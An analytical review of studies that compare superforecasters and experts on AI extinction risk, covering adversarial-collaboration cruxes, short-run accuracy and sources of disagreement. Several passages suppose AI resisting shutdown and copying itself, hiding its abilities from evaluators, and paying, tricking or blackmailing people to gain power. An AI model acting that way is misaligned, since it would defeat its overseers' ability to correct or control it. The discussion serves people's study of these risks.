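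At the end, participants were asked for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' answers largely matched. Both said the sceptics' best arguments were that extinction requires many things to go wrong, that killing every human is hard, and that the arguments for AI risk are mostly theoretical. They said the worried group's best arguments were that AI is improving quickly, that nobody knows how to make a very capable system reliably share human aims, and that competition will push developers to take risks. Both also mentioned *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

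The match was not perfect. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the sceptics' account of the worried group's views left out the first argument on that group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. This argument is the reverse of the sceptics' main one, and anyone who accepts it will start from a much higher probability. The worried group's account likewise had no separate entry for the sceptics' argument that 2100 is too soon, although one worried participant named delays in putting AI to use as the sceptics' most helpful point.

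The study describes all this as "moderate evidence" against misunderstanding as the cause in its executive summary, but as strong evidence in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because people can list an opponent's arguments without seeing why anyone finds them convincing, and some participants said that the other side still misunderstood them. Three of the eleven worried participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group, and one sceptic was dissatisfied with the worried group. Still, too little discussion is a much less plausible explanation here than in the XPT, where some participants had waited a week for a reply to a note. Participants in this study had regular calls with someone whose job was to disagree with them.

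### Which events before 2030 would change their minds

The groups might instead have disagreed because they expected different things from AI in the next few years. In that case, their forecasts for 2100 should converge once both groups assume the same near-term events. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising and about an hour on each of four questions the team had defined more carefully.

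These are the groups' median answers on some of the questions. If the event in a row did not happen, the worried group's median was about 19% to 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.1% to 0.2%.

| Event by 2030 | Worried group's probability | Sceptics' probability | Worried group's forecast for 2100 if it happens | Sceptics' forecast for 2100 if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
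| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Experts chosen by the worried group accept a theoretical solution to AI alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| AI changes or heavily influences an election result on its own initiative | 2% | 0.3% | 20% | 1% |
| Top superforecasters give at least a 90% chance that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 25% | 0.75% |
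| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.1% |
| The US government requires AI systems to be tested before release | 80% | 10% | 21% | 0.1% |

Both groups wanted to know whether people they already trusted would change their minds, but their other questions differed. The worried group's most informative questions were about alignment, dangerous abilities and war between major powers. The sceptics' were about lethal technology and AI systems seeking power in the real world. A theoretical solution to alignment would cut the worried group's median forecast to 2% and leave the sceptics' unchanged, since most sceptics had never found the theoretical problem convincing.

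Several popular topics had no value of information for the median person in either group: faster US growth, compulsory testing, a partisan split over AI, and AI systems that write review articles and best-selling apps. On growth, participants pointed out that the US economy had already grown by 4% a year during the internet boom. Two questions about instrumental convergence also scored zero, although both sides thought the idea important. One depended on four peer-reviewed demonstrations, which some participants considered too easy to produce.

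The crux that best narrowed the gap was the one about evaluators in the table's first row. It asks whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models have all three abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated its value of discrimination for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one worried participant. In the middle pair, the sceptic gave catastrophe 0.20% and the worried participant 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points:

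| | Sceptic | Worried participant | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Forecast for 2100 if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Forecast for 2100 if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The compromise probability for the crux is 22.2%. The crux would leave almost all of the pair's disagreement in place. Rosenberg and colleagues report that it would remove 5.35% of the disagreement, or about 1.2 of the 22.7 points. The 5.35% comes from their logarithmic measure of disagreement, and they seem to have applied that percentage to the gap in points. Calculated directly from the pair's forecasts, the expected gap is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points, so the crux would close about one point.

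This pair would move closer only if the evaluators did not find the abilities. If they did, the worried participant would become more worried and the gap would widen to 30 points. The group medians, however, would move closer in ratio terms if the evaluators found the abilities. The sceptics' median would rise from 0.1% to 1% and the worried group's would stay at 25%, shrinking the gap from 250-fold to 25-fold. But in the ten-minute version of almost the same question, the sceptics' median rose only to 0.25%.

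Some participants would move in the opposite direction from the rest of their group. One worried participant would drop from 60% to 3% if evaluators found the three abilities, reasoning that a dangerous system clever enough to have them would hide them, so a system that displayed them was probably safe. Two sceptics would both rise to 5%, one from 0.5% and the other from 0.02%. One of them feared an AI that spread like a virus.

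No single crux closed much of the gap. Several together might, but the team did not ask for forecasts that assumed more than one event. In the later study of conditional trees, assuming four alarming events together raised superforecasters' average forecast about elevenfold. The same increase would take the sceptics here from 0.12% to a little over 1%.

The answers were also unstable. One question asked about two AI-caused disasters within three years of each other, the second much larger than the first. Worried participants' median forecast for 2100 if this happened was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent an hour, so the same disasters raised their level of worry in the short version and lowered it in the longer one. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. A crux that seems to close one point of a 22.7-point gap is hard to distinguish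 from noise of this size.

### How much of the dispute is about timing

The groups may have expected much the same future but at different speeds. At a participant's suggestion, the team asked everyone about a wider set of outcomes over a thousand years. The bad outcomes were extinction caused by AI, the loss of at least half the population, and a fall in human well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale. The median country scored about 5.7 in 2020–2022.

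| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Worried group's median | Sceptics' median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Over the whole thousand years, the worried group gave a 40% chance of a bad outcome and the sceptics 30%. The sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to almost 40% rather than 30%, because medians calculated separately need not add up to the median of the total. With either figure, the two groups nearly agree, though they had seemed to differ by a factor of 200.

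The groups also agreed about when AI would become very capable. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median worried participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at mental work in more than 95% of economically important fields. They disagreed about what would come next. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of them answered "never".

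The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. A few important tasks might still need people, as with self-driving cars, which handle most situations but not all. Robots might lag far behind software, and an AI without robots would struggle to control physical resources. Society might also decide not to use the technology widely. The median sceptic thought there was a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with 4% for the median worried participant. The worried group replied that an AI could pay, trick or blackmail people into acting for it, and that it would speed up the research needed to remove the other obstacles.

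But timing can't explain the whole dispute, because the broad category of bad outcomes combines very different futures. The sceptics' medians for the three kinds of AI-caused extinction before 2100 add up to about 0.06%, less than a hundredth of their 7.6% for all bad outcomes. Most of the rest is low well-being, which they thought more likely than the worried group did. The worried group's medians for extinction add up to 15.5%, a little under half of its 35% for all bad outcomes.

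If those proportions stayed the same for a thousand years, the sceptics' chance of extinction would be about 0.24% and the worried group's about 18%, still a 75-fold gap. But the proportions might well change. One sceptic said their view of the risk would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. The team did not ask about extinction separately after 2100, so nobody knows how much of the sceptics' 30% is extinction, the disaster the worried group fears.

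Answers to another question suggest a deeper disagreement. When the team asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were 32% and 1%. This gap is much smaller than the one for existential catastrophe, so part of the original dispute was about whether a few people would survive, but the medians still differ by a factor of 32.

The groups also disagreed about the goals a powerful AI would have. The worried group thought almost any ambitious goal would bring an AI into conflict with humans over resources. The sceptics thought only a small share of possible goals would require human extinction. One sceptic put the chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and thought some fellow sceptics would find even that too high. Someone with this view could accept the worried group's dates and still give a much lower forecast.

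The worried group also gave a higher median probability, 38% compared with the sceptics' 13.5%, to a future by 2100 with powerful AI and very high well-being (above 8 out of 10). The sceptics gave more probability to futures in which powerful AI exists and life is about as good as it is now. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how much AI will transform the world this century, for better or worse.

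Even a shared forecast of rapid change might not bring the groups together. Their median forecasts of the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070 were 43% and 2%, and the two groups' answers didn't overlap. When they assumed that such growth would happen, ten participants became more worried, eight became less worried and four didn't change their forecasts. Some took the growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI. Others thought it would show that people had learned to control powerful AI, since humanity would have survived long enough to measure it.

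### Who took part and what the questions meant

Open Philanthropy funded the study, its staff recommended many of the worried participants, and its researchers were to judge whether AI had caused a catastrophe. A different set of AI specialists might have given lower forecasts and different arguments. The team recruited this way because critics of the XPT had asked for people who could make the strongest case for AI risk. That is a good way to test whether the best available arguments persuade sceptics, but the 20% can't be taken to represent AI specialists in general.

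The sceptics were also a selected group. All of them had already spent months in the XPT, where they could read and debate the case for AI risk, and had still given extinction less than 1%. People who are easily persuaded by that case were less likely to qualify. The study therefore shows that another eight weeks did little to change the minds of people who had already resisted the argument, but newcomers might have moved further.

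The ranking of the cruxes is also fragile because each side had only eleven people. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this by repeatedly drawing new groups of eleven at random from the real participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and ranking the cruxes again each time. A few questions stayed near the top for the worried group, but most of the order among the sceptics was noise. The team had kept the groups small so that participants could engage with each other in depth, which made it less certain which cruxes matter.

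The wording of the best crux is open to dispute. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked what "avoiding shutdown" requires. It could mean only that when someone switches off one copy of an AI, other copies start replacements, or it could mean that the AI can break into secure private computer clusters and run there undetected, which would be far harder. The detailed rules require a test in real-world conditions or a close simulation, but let the evaluators decide what counts as effective. A sceptic who pictures the easy version and a worried participant who pictures the hard one would give different forecasts even if they would react the same way to the same event.

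The crux can resolve positively at any time before its deadline of 31 December 2030, but it can't resolve negatively until then. For a positive resolution, evaluators would have to establish all three abilities, so a report that a model can copy itself would not be enough.

Asking the same 22 people again as the questions resolve would show whether they react as they predicted, which there is reason to doubt. Rosenberg and colleagues note that worried participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts. But within the same two months, three of them lowered their forecasts because governments and the public had started to pay attention.

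## Whether short-run accuracy shows whose long-run forecast to trust

The cruxes in that study won't all resolve until the end of 2030, but the same kinds of people have made many shorter-term forecasts whose outcomes are now known. If one side had clearly done better on those, it would be natural to give its forecasts for 2100 more weight.

Using short-run accuracy to decide whose long-run forecast to trust assumes that the skill behind good forecasts about next year also works for the distant future. But a question about extinction by 2100 differs from an ordinary tournament question in its horizon, its subject and the size of the probabilities, and any of these differences might keep the skill from carrying over. For example, a meteorologist's excellent record on tomorrow's rain is very little evidence of how well she would predict the climate in 2100.

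The low probabilities may be the biggest obstacle. The tournaments that first identified superforecasters asked about events that the question writers thought were 10% to 90% likely. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, expect the benefit of superforecasting methods to fall towards zero as events get rarer, and say nobody had tested those methods on extreme risks. Rare events also give forecasters hardly any feedback. Suppose one person gives each of a hundred unrelated disasters a 0.1% chance and another gives each 1%. If none of them happens, someone who had trusted the two equally should now place about 71% of that trust in the first person, so even a hundred outcomes would not settle a tenfold disagreement.

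Trust in AI forecasters now depends on the same assumption. They equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how that success decays on other kinds of question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard of catastrophe forecasts by several leading language models, and justifies it partly by the models' accuracy on ordinary questions.

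### What 38 resolved questions showed

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 XPT questions that had resolved by then. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored far worse, 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the 3rd percentile.

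Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat trend extrapolation.

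Short-run accuracy doesn't show that the simple rules deserve the most trust about 2100. The no-change rule, for example, gives extinction a probability of zero every year, so its record will be perfect unless and until extinction happens.

The near-tie in overall accuracy hides a clear difference on AI. Three of the resolved questions were about language models' scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). A fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. These are the probabilities each group gave to what happened:

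| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the superforecasters were further off. The four outcomes weren't independent, because the same general improvement in language models drove all of them. If they are counted as a single piece of evidence, with a typical likelihood ratio of 2.8, someone who had trusted the groups equally on AI progress should now place 74% of that trust in the experts. If the outcomes had been independent, the multiples would combine to a likelihood ratio of about 65, and the experts' share would be 98%.

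On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake of expecting too much progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

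The AI specialists and the climate specialists were different people, but both groups expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did. That expectation made the specialists' forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Part of the AI experts' success may therefore reflect a general tendency among people who choose to work on a technology to expect fast progress, rather than knowledge about AI in particular.

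### What a correlation near zero can rule out

The institute also checked whether participants who were more accurate in the short run gave higher or lower estimates of the various risks for 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

A study of 169 people can easily miss a weak relationship. At that size, an observed correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the study would miss a true correlation of 0.15 about half the time.

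The accuracy scores are also noisy, so the study could miss even stronger relationships. Participants answered only a random selection of the shorter-run questions, many of which did little to separate good forecasters from bad ones. This noise multiplies the correlation by the square root of the scores' *reliability*, the share of their variance that reflects lasting skill instead of luck. Nobody has published that share for the XPT, but if it were a quarter, a correlation of 0.3 between skill and views on risk would show up as 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, and the study would again have only an even chance of finding it.

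A correlation of 0.3 would still explain very little of the spread. If the middle half of the forecasts covers a factor of ten, as it did for many XPT groups and questions, the forecasts of two people two standard deviations apart in skill would typically differ by less than a factor of three. The XPT result can't show that skill is irrelevant to views on extinction, but it makes skill an unlikely explanation for hundredfold differences.

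The overall score also combines subjects where an outlook helps with subjects where the same outlook hurts. A participant who expected all technology to advance slowly would have lost points on AI and gained them on climate, and might have finished near the middle. A score based only on AI questions would be more relevant to forecasts of extinction from AI, but it would depend on a few outcomes that were mostly correlated.

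The only large difference in accuracy was between the participants and the public. When the public answered in percentages, their median for extinction from AI fell between the superforecasters' and the experts', so this difference doesn't support either group's forecast over the other's.

### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

The XPT's resolved questions had horizons of about three years at most. Evidence on longer horizons is scarce because, as Open Philanthropy notes, old long-range forecasts were often too imprecise to score. Tetlock had some precise ones from his earlier research on political experts. In 1988 and 1997 he asked small groups which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers over the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked which borders would change. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski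 and colleagues, 2024) scored these forecasts, the last of which resolved in 2022.

Specialists in nuclear proliferation beat the other forecasters, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. They also raised fewer false alarms. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance. Errors also grew about 2.5 times faster with forecast length on borders than on proliferation. So the advantage specialists had on proliferation at shorter range lasted to 25 years, while on borders they showed no advantage at either range.

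This is some of the best evidence that skill can last for decades, but it is thin. Thirteen people took part in 1988, including four proliferation specialists, and 34 took part in 1997, including eleven specialists. They spent about a minute on each country and chose from a scale in steps of ten percentage points, so anything below 5% became zero. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance.

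The study compares specialists with non-specialists, not people with good and bad short-run records, so it gives more support for trusting experts in some fields than for trusting superforecasters. It also suggests that much of the spread at long range may be noise. A pooling method designed to draw out each forecaster's separate knowledge did best at 5 and 10 years, but a plain average did slightly better at 25 years.

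In 1997 the same people estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The last two columns below show what each group should have said if it thought the risk was the same in every decade. For example, a 5% risk per decade means a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40% risk over a century.

| Nuclear weapon used by | Specialists | Others | Specialists, at constant risk | Others, at constant risk |
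|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 5% | 13% | 5% | 13% |
| 2022 | 11% | 18% | 12% | 29% |
| 2047 | 29% | 30% | 23% | 50% |
| 2097 | 40% | 42% | 40% | 75% |

The specialists scored better up to 2022, but this doesn't help anyone choose between the forecasts for 2097, because the groups agree. They seem to agree for different reasons. The specialists' answers are close to those of someone who expects a constant risk. The others either expected the risk to fall or, like many people, didn't raise their forecasts enough for the longer period.

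The specialists' better score also depended on there being no nuclear war. Whenever a feared event doesn't happen, whoever gave it the lowest probability gets the best score. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than the others (0.85 against 0.73).

### Events since 2025

More recently, between August and September 2025, the institute asked LEAP, its standing panel, for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). The middle half of the experts' answers for 2030 ran from 10% to 50%.

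The experts with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was a year or a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Press reports later identified it as the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The experts with low forecasts tended to dismiss such statements or point out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years.

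Some low forecasts may have reflected the question's rules more than the forecasters' views about AI. The question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, recognises the solution, and the institute's rules require at least two years to pass after publication. For the one problem solved before the survey, the wait was seven years. Someone who correctly predicted the mathematical progress could therefore still have given a low forecast for 2030.

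But most of the panel probably wasn't applying that rule strictly. Under it, a success by the end of 2027 would have required publication by the end of 2025, only months after the survey. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, noticed this and gave success by the end of 2027 a 2% chance, as he explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The median expert gave it 10%. Mayland gave 2030 a 40% chance, double the panel's figure, so reading the rules closely didn't have to lead to a low forecast.

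The superforecasters' median for 2030 was 20.5% and the experts' was 20.4%, so the outcome won't help anyone choose between the two groups.

Todd (2026) does rank the groups in a broader comparison, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which scored their forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd says his own forecasts were also too slow.

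LEAP's members have since raised their estimates of how important AI will be by 2040. The panel's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, repeated a question on this from the first survey. On its scale, 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

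The gap between the two groups' averages roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17. It is less clear whether individuals moved closer together. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%, which suggests some agreement. But 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by as much, so most of the large changes cancelled out.

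The superforecasters now forecast slightly earlier dates for AI progress than the experts do. The survey asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning an affordable AI system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median forecast in both groups gave this an 80% chance before 2100. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The superforecasters also expected that by 2028 AI would be 80% reliable at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, while the experts expected this by 2030. For the end of 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to manage tasks of 3.5 hours and the median expert 3.4. METR's tests put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

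In the XPT, the superforecasters' date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts'. The later forecasts used different definitions and different people, so the comparison doesn't measure exactly how far anyone's views moved, but the earlier disagreement about how fast AI will advance has largely disappeared.

### Progress and catastrophe

The case for giving AI experts more weight is that they were less wrong about AI, both on the XPT's benchmarks and in Todd's comparison. Their record also removes one of the sceptics' reasons for discounting them, because a superforecaster who thought in 2022 that people in the field exaggerate what AI can do has since seen them underestimate it.

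Sceptics can reply that how fast AI improves and whether it kills everyone are different questions. The LEAP experts' answers support this. The panel gives an 80% chance of artificial general intelligence this century, with 2050 as the middle date, which implies about a 40% chance by 2050. Yet the median expert gives only a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by then. Likewise, the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at most mental work by 2100, but only a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe.

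The XPT's figures give a rough estimate of how much the superforecasters' error about speed could matter. Their median date for advanced AI was 2060, so a typical superforecaster already thought it more likely than not by 2100. If the danger depends only on whether advanced AI arrives by then, being certain that it will would less than double their 0.38% estimate for extinction. Faster progress might also leave less time to prepare. LEAP's experts think catastrophe by 2100 is five times as likely if progress is rapid as if it is slow, and multiplying the superforecasters' estimate by five would raise it to 1.9%. This is a substantial correction, but the result is still below the 3% given by the XPT's experts, and it assumes the superforecasters were certain that progress would be slow.

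Another problem with rewarding accuracy about AI progress is that it would favor company leaders, who came closest by Todd's account. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of disaster from AI at 25%. Company leaders know what their unreleased models can do and decide what to release next, which helps them predict the next year or two but gives them no comparable advantage in predicting whether governments and developers will keep AI under control in 2080.

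The next XPT questions resolve in 2030, and they will again test forecasts of progress more than forecasts of harm. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and the experts gave 9%. If he does, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in the experts' favour, and if he doesn't, it will be about 1.1 in the superforecasters' favour. Both groups forecast about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030.

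## Whether the spread comes from evidence or temperament

If short-run records can't show whose long-run forecast to trust, it may help to know why people's forecasts differ. If they differ because people have seen different evidence, sharing it should narrow the gap, and forecasts should vary with how much people know. A person's forecast about AI should also be a poor guide to her forecast about nuclear war, because evidence about one is rarely evidence about the other. If they differ because of temperament, a stable disposition that shifts forecasts on unrelated questions, the same people should give high numbers for every danger, and argument should hardly change their forecasts.

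These predictions overlap. Someone who has studied how badly governments handle emergencies has good reason to raise all her forecasts. Evidence can also fail to persuade people who don't trust its source.

### People who fear AI also fear pandemics and nuclear war

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that predictions about risk in the XPT were "highly correlated across topics". Participants who gave higher figures for AI also tended to give higher figures for biological and nuclear risks. This is the best evidence for temperament, but even a strong correlation would leave much of the spread unexplained. Suppose the correlation between any two risks was 0.5 on a logarithmic scale, and came entirely from a personal tendency to give high or low figures that affected every risk equally. That tendency would account for half of the variance on each risk. Removing it would shrink a typical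 hundredfold gap between forecasters to 100^√0.5, or about 26-fold.

Other things could produce the same correlation. A person who never writes a number below 1% will give high forecasts for everything. AI could also help someone design a pathogen, so anyone who becomes more worried about AI has a reason to worry more about pandemics. Experts gave higher figures than superforecasters for every man-made risk, which would create a correlation across the whole sample even if there were none within either group.

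In the podcast interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger suggested that the correlation might reflect beliefs about how fragile or resilient the world is, such as whether regulators generally do their job well. Such a belief could come from temperament or from living through a badly managed pandemic.

Whatever the tilt is, it doesn't affect every forecast. The two groups agreed about natural disasters, which have a geological record. A general outlook seems to matter most when there is no record of past events to count.

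Another test is whether experts are more worried than superforecasters even outside their own field, where they have no special knowledge. The headline figures only weakly suggest that they are. The median expert put extinction from any cause at 6%, and 32 of the 80 experts specialised in AI. If everyone answered, at least 40 experts gave 6% or more, so at least eight of them were not AI specialists. But those eight may still have been worried mainly about risks in their own field, since 15 of the 48 other experts specialised in long-run risks generally, and a nuclear specialist could reach 6% through worry about nuclear war alone.

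Research on ordinary fears suggests that a person can have both a general disposition and a specific one. *What's the Risk?* found that very fearful people overestimated how badly all kinds of unpleasant encounters would turn out, especially the kind they feared. The XPT experts' pattern looks similar, with higher figures for every man-made risk and the widest gap in percentage points on AI. Specialist knowledge would also produce that pattern. *Age Group Differences in Household Accident Risk Perceptions* notes that psychologists haven't settled whether people have one general attitude to risk or a separate one for each area of life. One large analysis found signs of both.

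### What happens when people hear the arguments

The gap barely narrowed over months of discussion in the XPT and eight more weeks in the adversarial collaboration. Karger said in his podcast interview that he saw no evidence that even 1,000 hours on the later project would have brought agreement.

That counts against the evidence hypothesis, but less than it seems to. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that the participants started from different priors and got little new evidence about AI from talking to each other. They mostly exchanged arguments, many of which the other side already knew. Actual events seem to have reduced disagreement more than discussion did. By 2026, unlike in 2022, superforecasters and experts largely agreed about how fast AI would advance, although the questions and the people had changed.

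People who are new to the subject do change their views. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, and he spoke for about 13 minutes on why it would kill everyone. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

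Before and after, people chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. One had heard nothing about the subject before, and these are the results for the rest:

| How much they already knew | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
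|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The evidence hypothesis explains this well. People who had already heard the arguments had less to learn, so they moved less. If temperament alone caused the spread, we would not expect an hour's talk to move most of the newcomers. The result also helps explain why XPT participants barely changed their minds, since many had known the main arguments for years.

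But the estimates people gave before the talk fit the evidence hypothesis badly. People who knew a great deal gave much the same answers as people who knew little, and the two groups should have differed if knowledge determined their views. This result may not apply to other people, because the audience had chosen to attend an event for a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate before the talk was already in the 40–60% range.

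The survey had no control group, and people may have raised their answers because they had just listened to someone arguing for a high one. The average answer rose by only about six points. The median moved up to the 60–80% range, which makes the rise look like 20 points because the ranges were wide. A persuasive sceptic might have lowered the same newcomers' answers. The survey therefore shows that newcomers can be persuaded, but not that they ended up closer to the truth. Their confidence also rose more than anyone else's.

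*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least worried were the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Only 21% of the experts had heard of one such idea, instrumental convergence. The experts fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent.

Ignorance may therefore explain why some AI researchers aren't worried, though the survey can't rule out the reverse, that worry leads people to read about AI safety. But ignorance can't explain the views of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, who listed instrumental convergence among the other side's best arguments and still gave catastrophe a 0.12% chance.

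### Extreme about 2100 but not about next year

In their 2025 paper in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, Karger and colleagues suggest that XPT participants may have failed to persuade each other because people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when nobody will be able to embarrass them with the result. They say the lack of persuasion would be puzzling if participants were carefully weighing faint clues about the distant future. Their explanation relies on neither missing evidence nor a fixed disposition.

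A forecaster who overstates what AI will do by next year will soon look foolish, a risk she doesn't run with a forecast for 2100. If the account is right, people with strong views should therefore make restrained forecasts about the near future and extreme ones about the distant future. Karger and colleagues found this pattern among the participants most worried about AI, whose forecasts were particularly extreme only at long range.

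An honest forecaster could show the same pattern. Suppose she thinks AI will pose no risk of extinction until 2035 and a 0.4% risk every year after that. Her forecast for 2030 is zero, like a sceptic's, and her forecast for 2100 is 1 − 0.996⁶⁵, or about 23%. She would expect nothing unusual in the next few years even if no one were going to check her forecasts.

If distance from feedback frees people to say what they like, it should make low forecasts lower as well as high forecasts higher. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration began with a forecast of one in a billion, and is also unlikely to be embarrassed by any outcome before 2100.

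Asking the same forecasters about harmless subjects would help distinguish the two explanations. If worried forecasters give extreme answers about 2100 because nobody can check them, they should also give extreme answers to other distant questions they have strong opinions about, such as a country's population or the price of energy. If they do so because they expect dangerous AI to arrive after 2030, their answers should be extreme only on questions that depend on AI.

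### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues had four hypotheses about why sceptics and worried people disagreed: poor engagement, different short-term expectations, different long-term expectations, and differences in worldview that go beyond AI. Karger concluded that the first two were wrong and that significant evidence supported the last two.

The sceptics tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes. Humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, and new technologies take longer to spread than their inventors expect. The worried group started from what happened to other animals when humans arrived. Large mammals died out on most continents, and the group inferred that a species that meets a more intelligent one has poor prospects. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics applied this to the claim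 that AI would kill everyone, while the worried group applied it to the claim that people would go on living safely beside something much cleverer.

The starting point also determines which outcome people break into steps. Several sceptics reasoned that extinction needs a long series of things to go wrong, while several worried participants reasoned that survival needs a long series to go right. One of the worried participants, called Teshi in the report, named the two styles "default-success" and "default-failure".

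These styles can produce the whole gap from moderate-sounding probabilities. Suppose a sceptic thinks extinction requires four steps and gives each a 20% chance once the earlier ones have happened. Her forecast of extinction is 0.2⁴ = 0.16%. A worried person thinks survival requires four successes and gives each a 95% chance. His forecast of extinction is 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%. The two forecasts differ by a factor of more than a hundred and are close to the actual figures of 0.12% and 20%.

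They can't both be right about the same future, so each could use the other's list as a check. The sceptic could ask whether she really believes the four safeguards together are 99.84% certain to hold, and the worried man could ask which sequence of events adds up to his 18.5%. Participants in the project had weeks to do this but mostly kept their original style.

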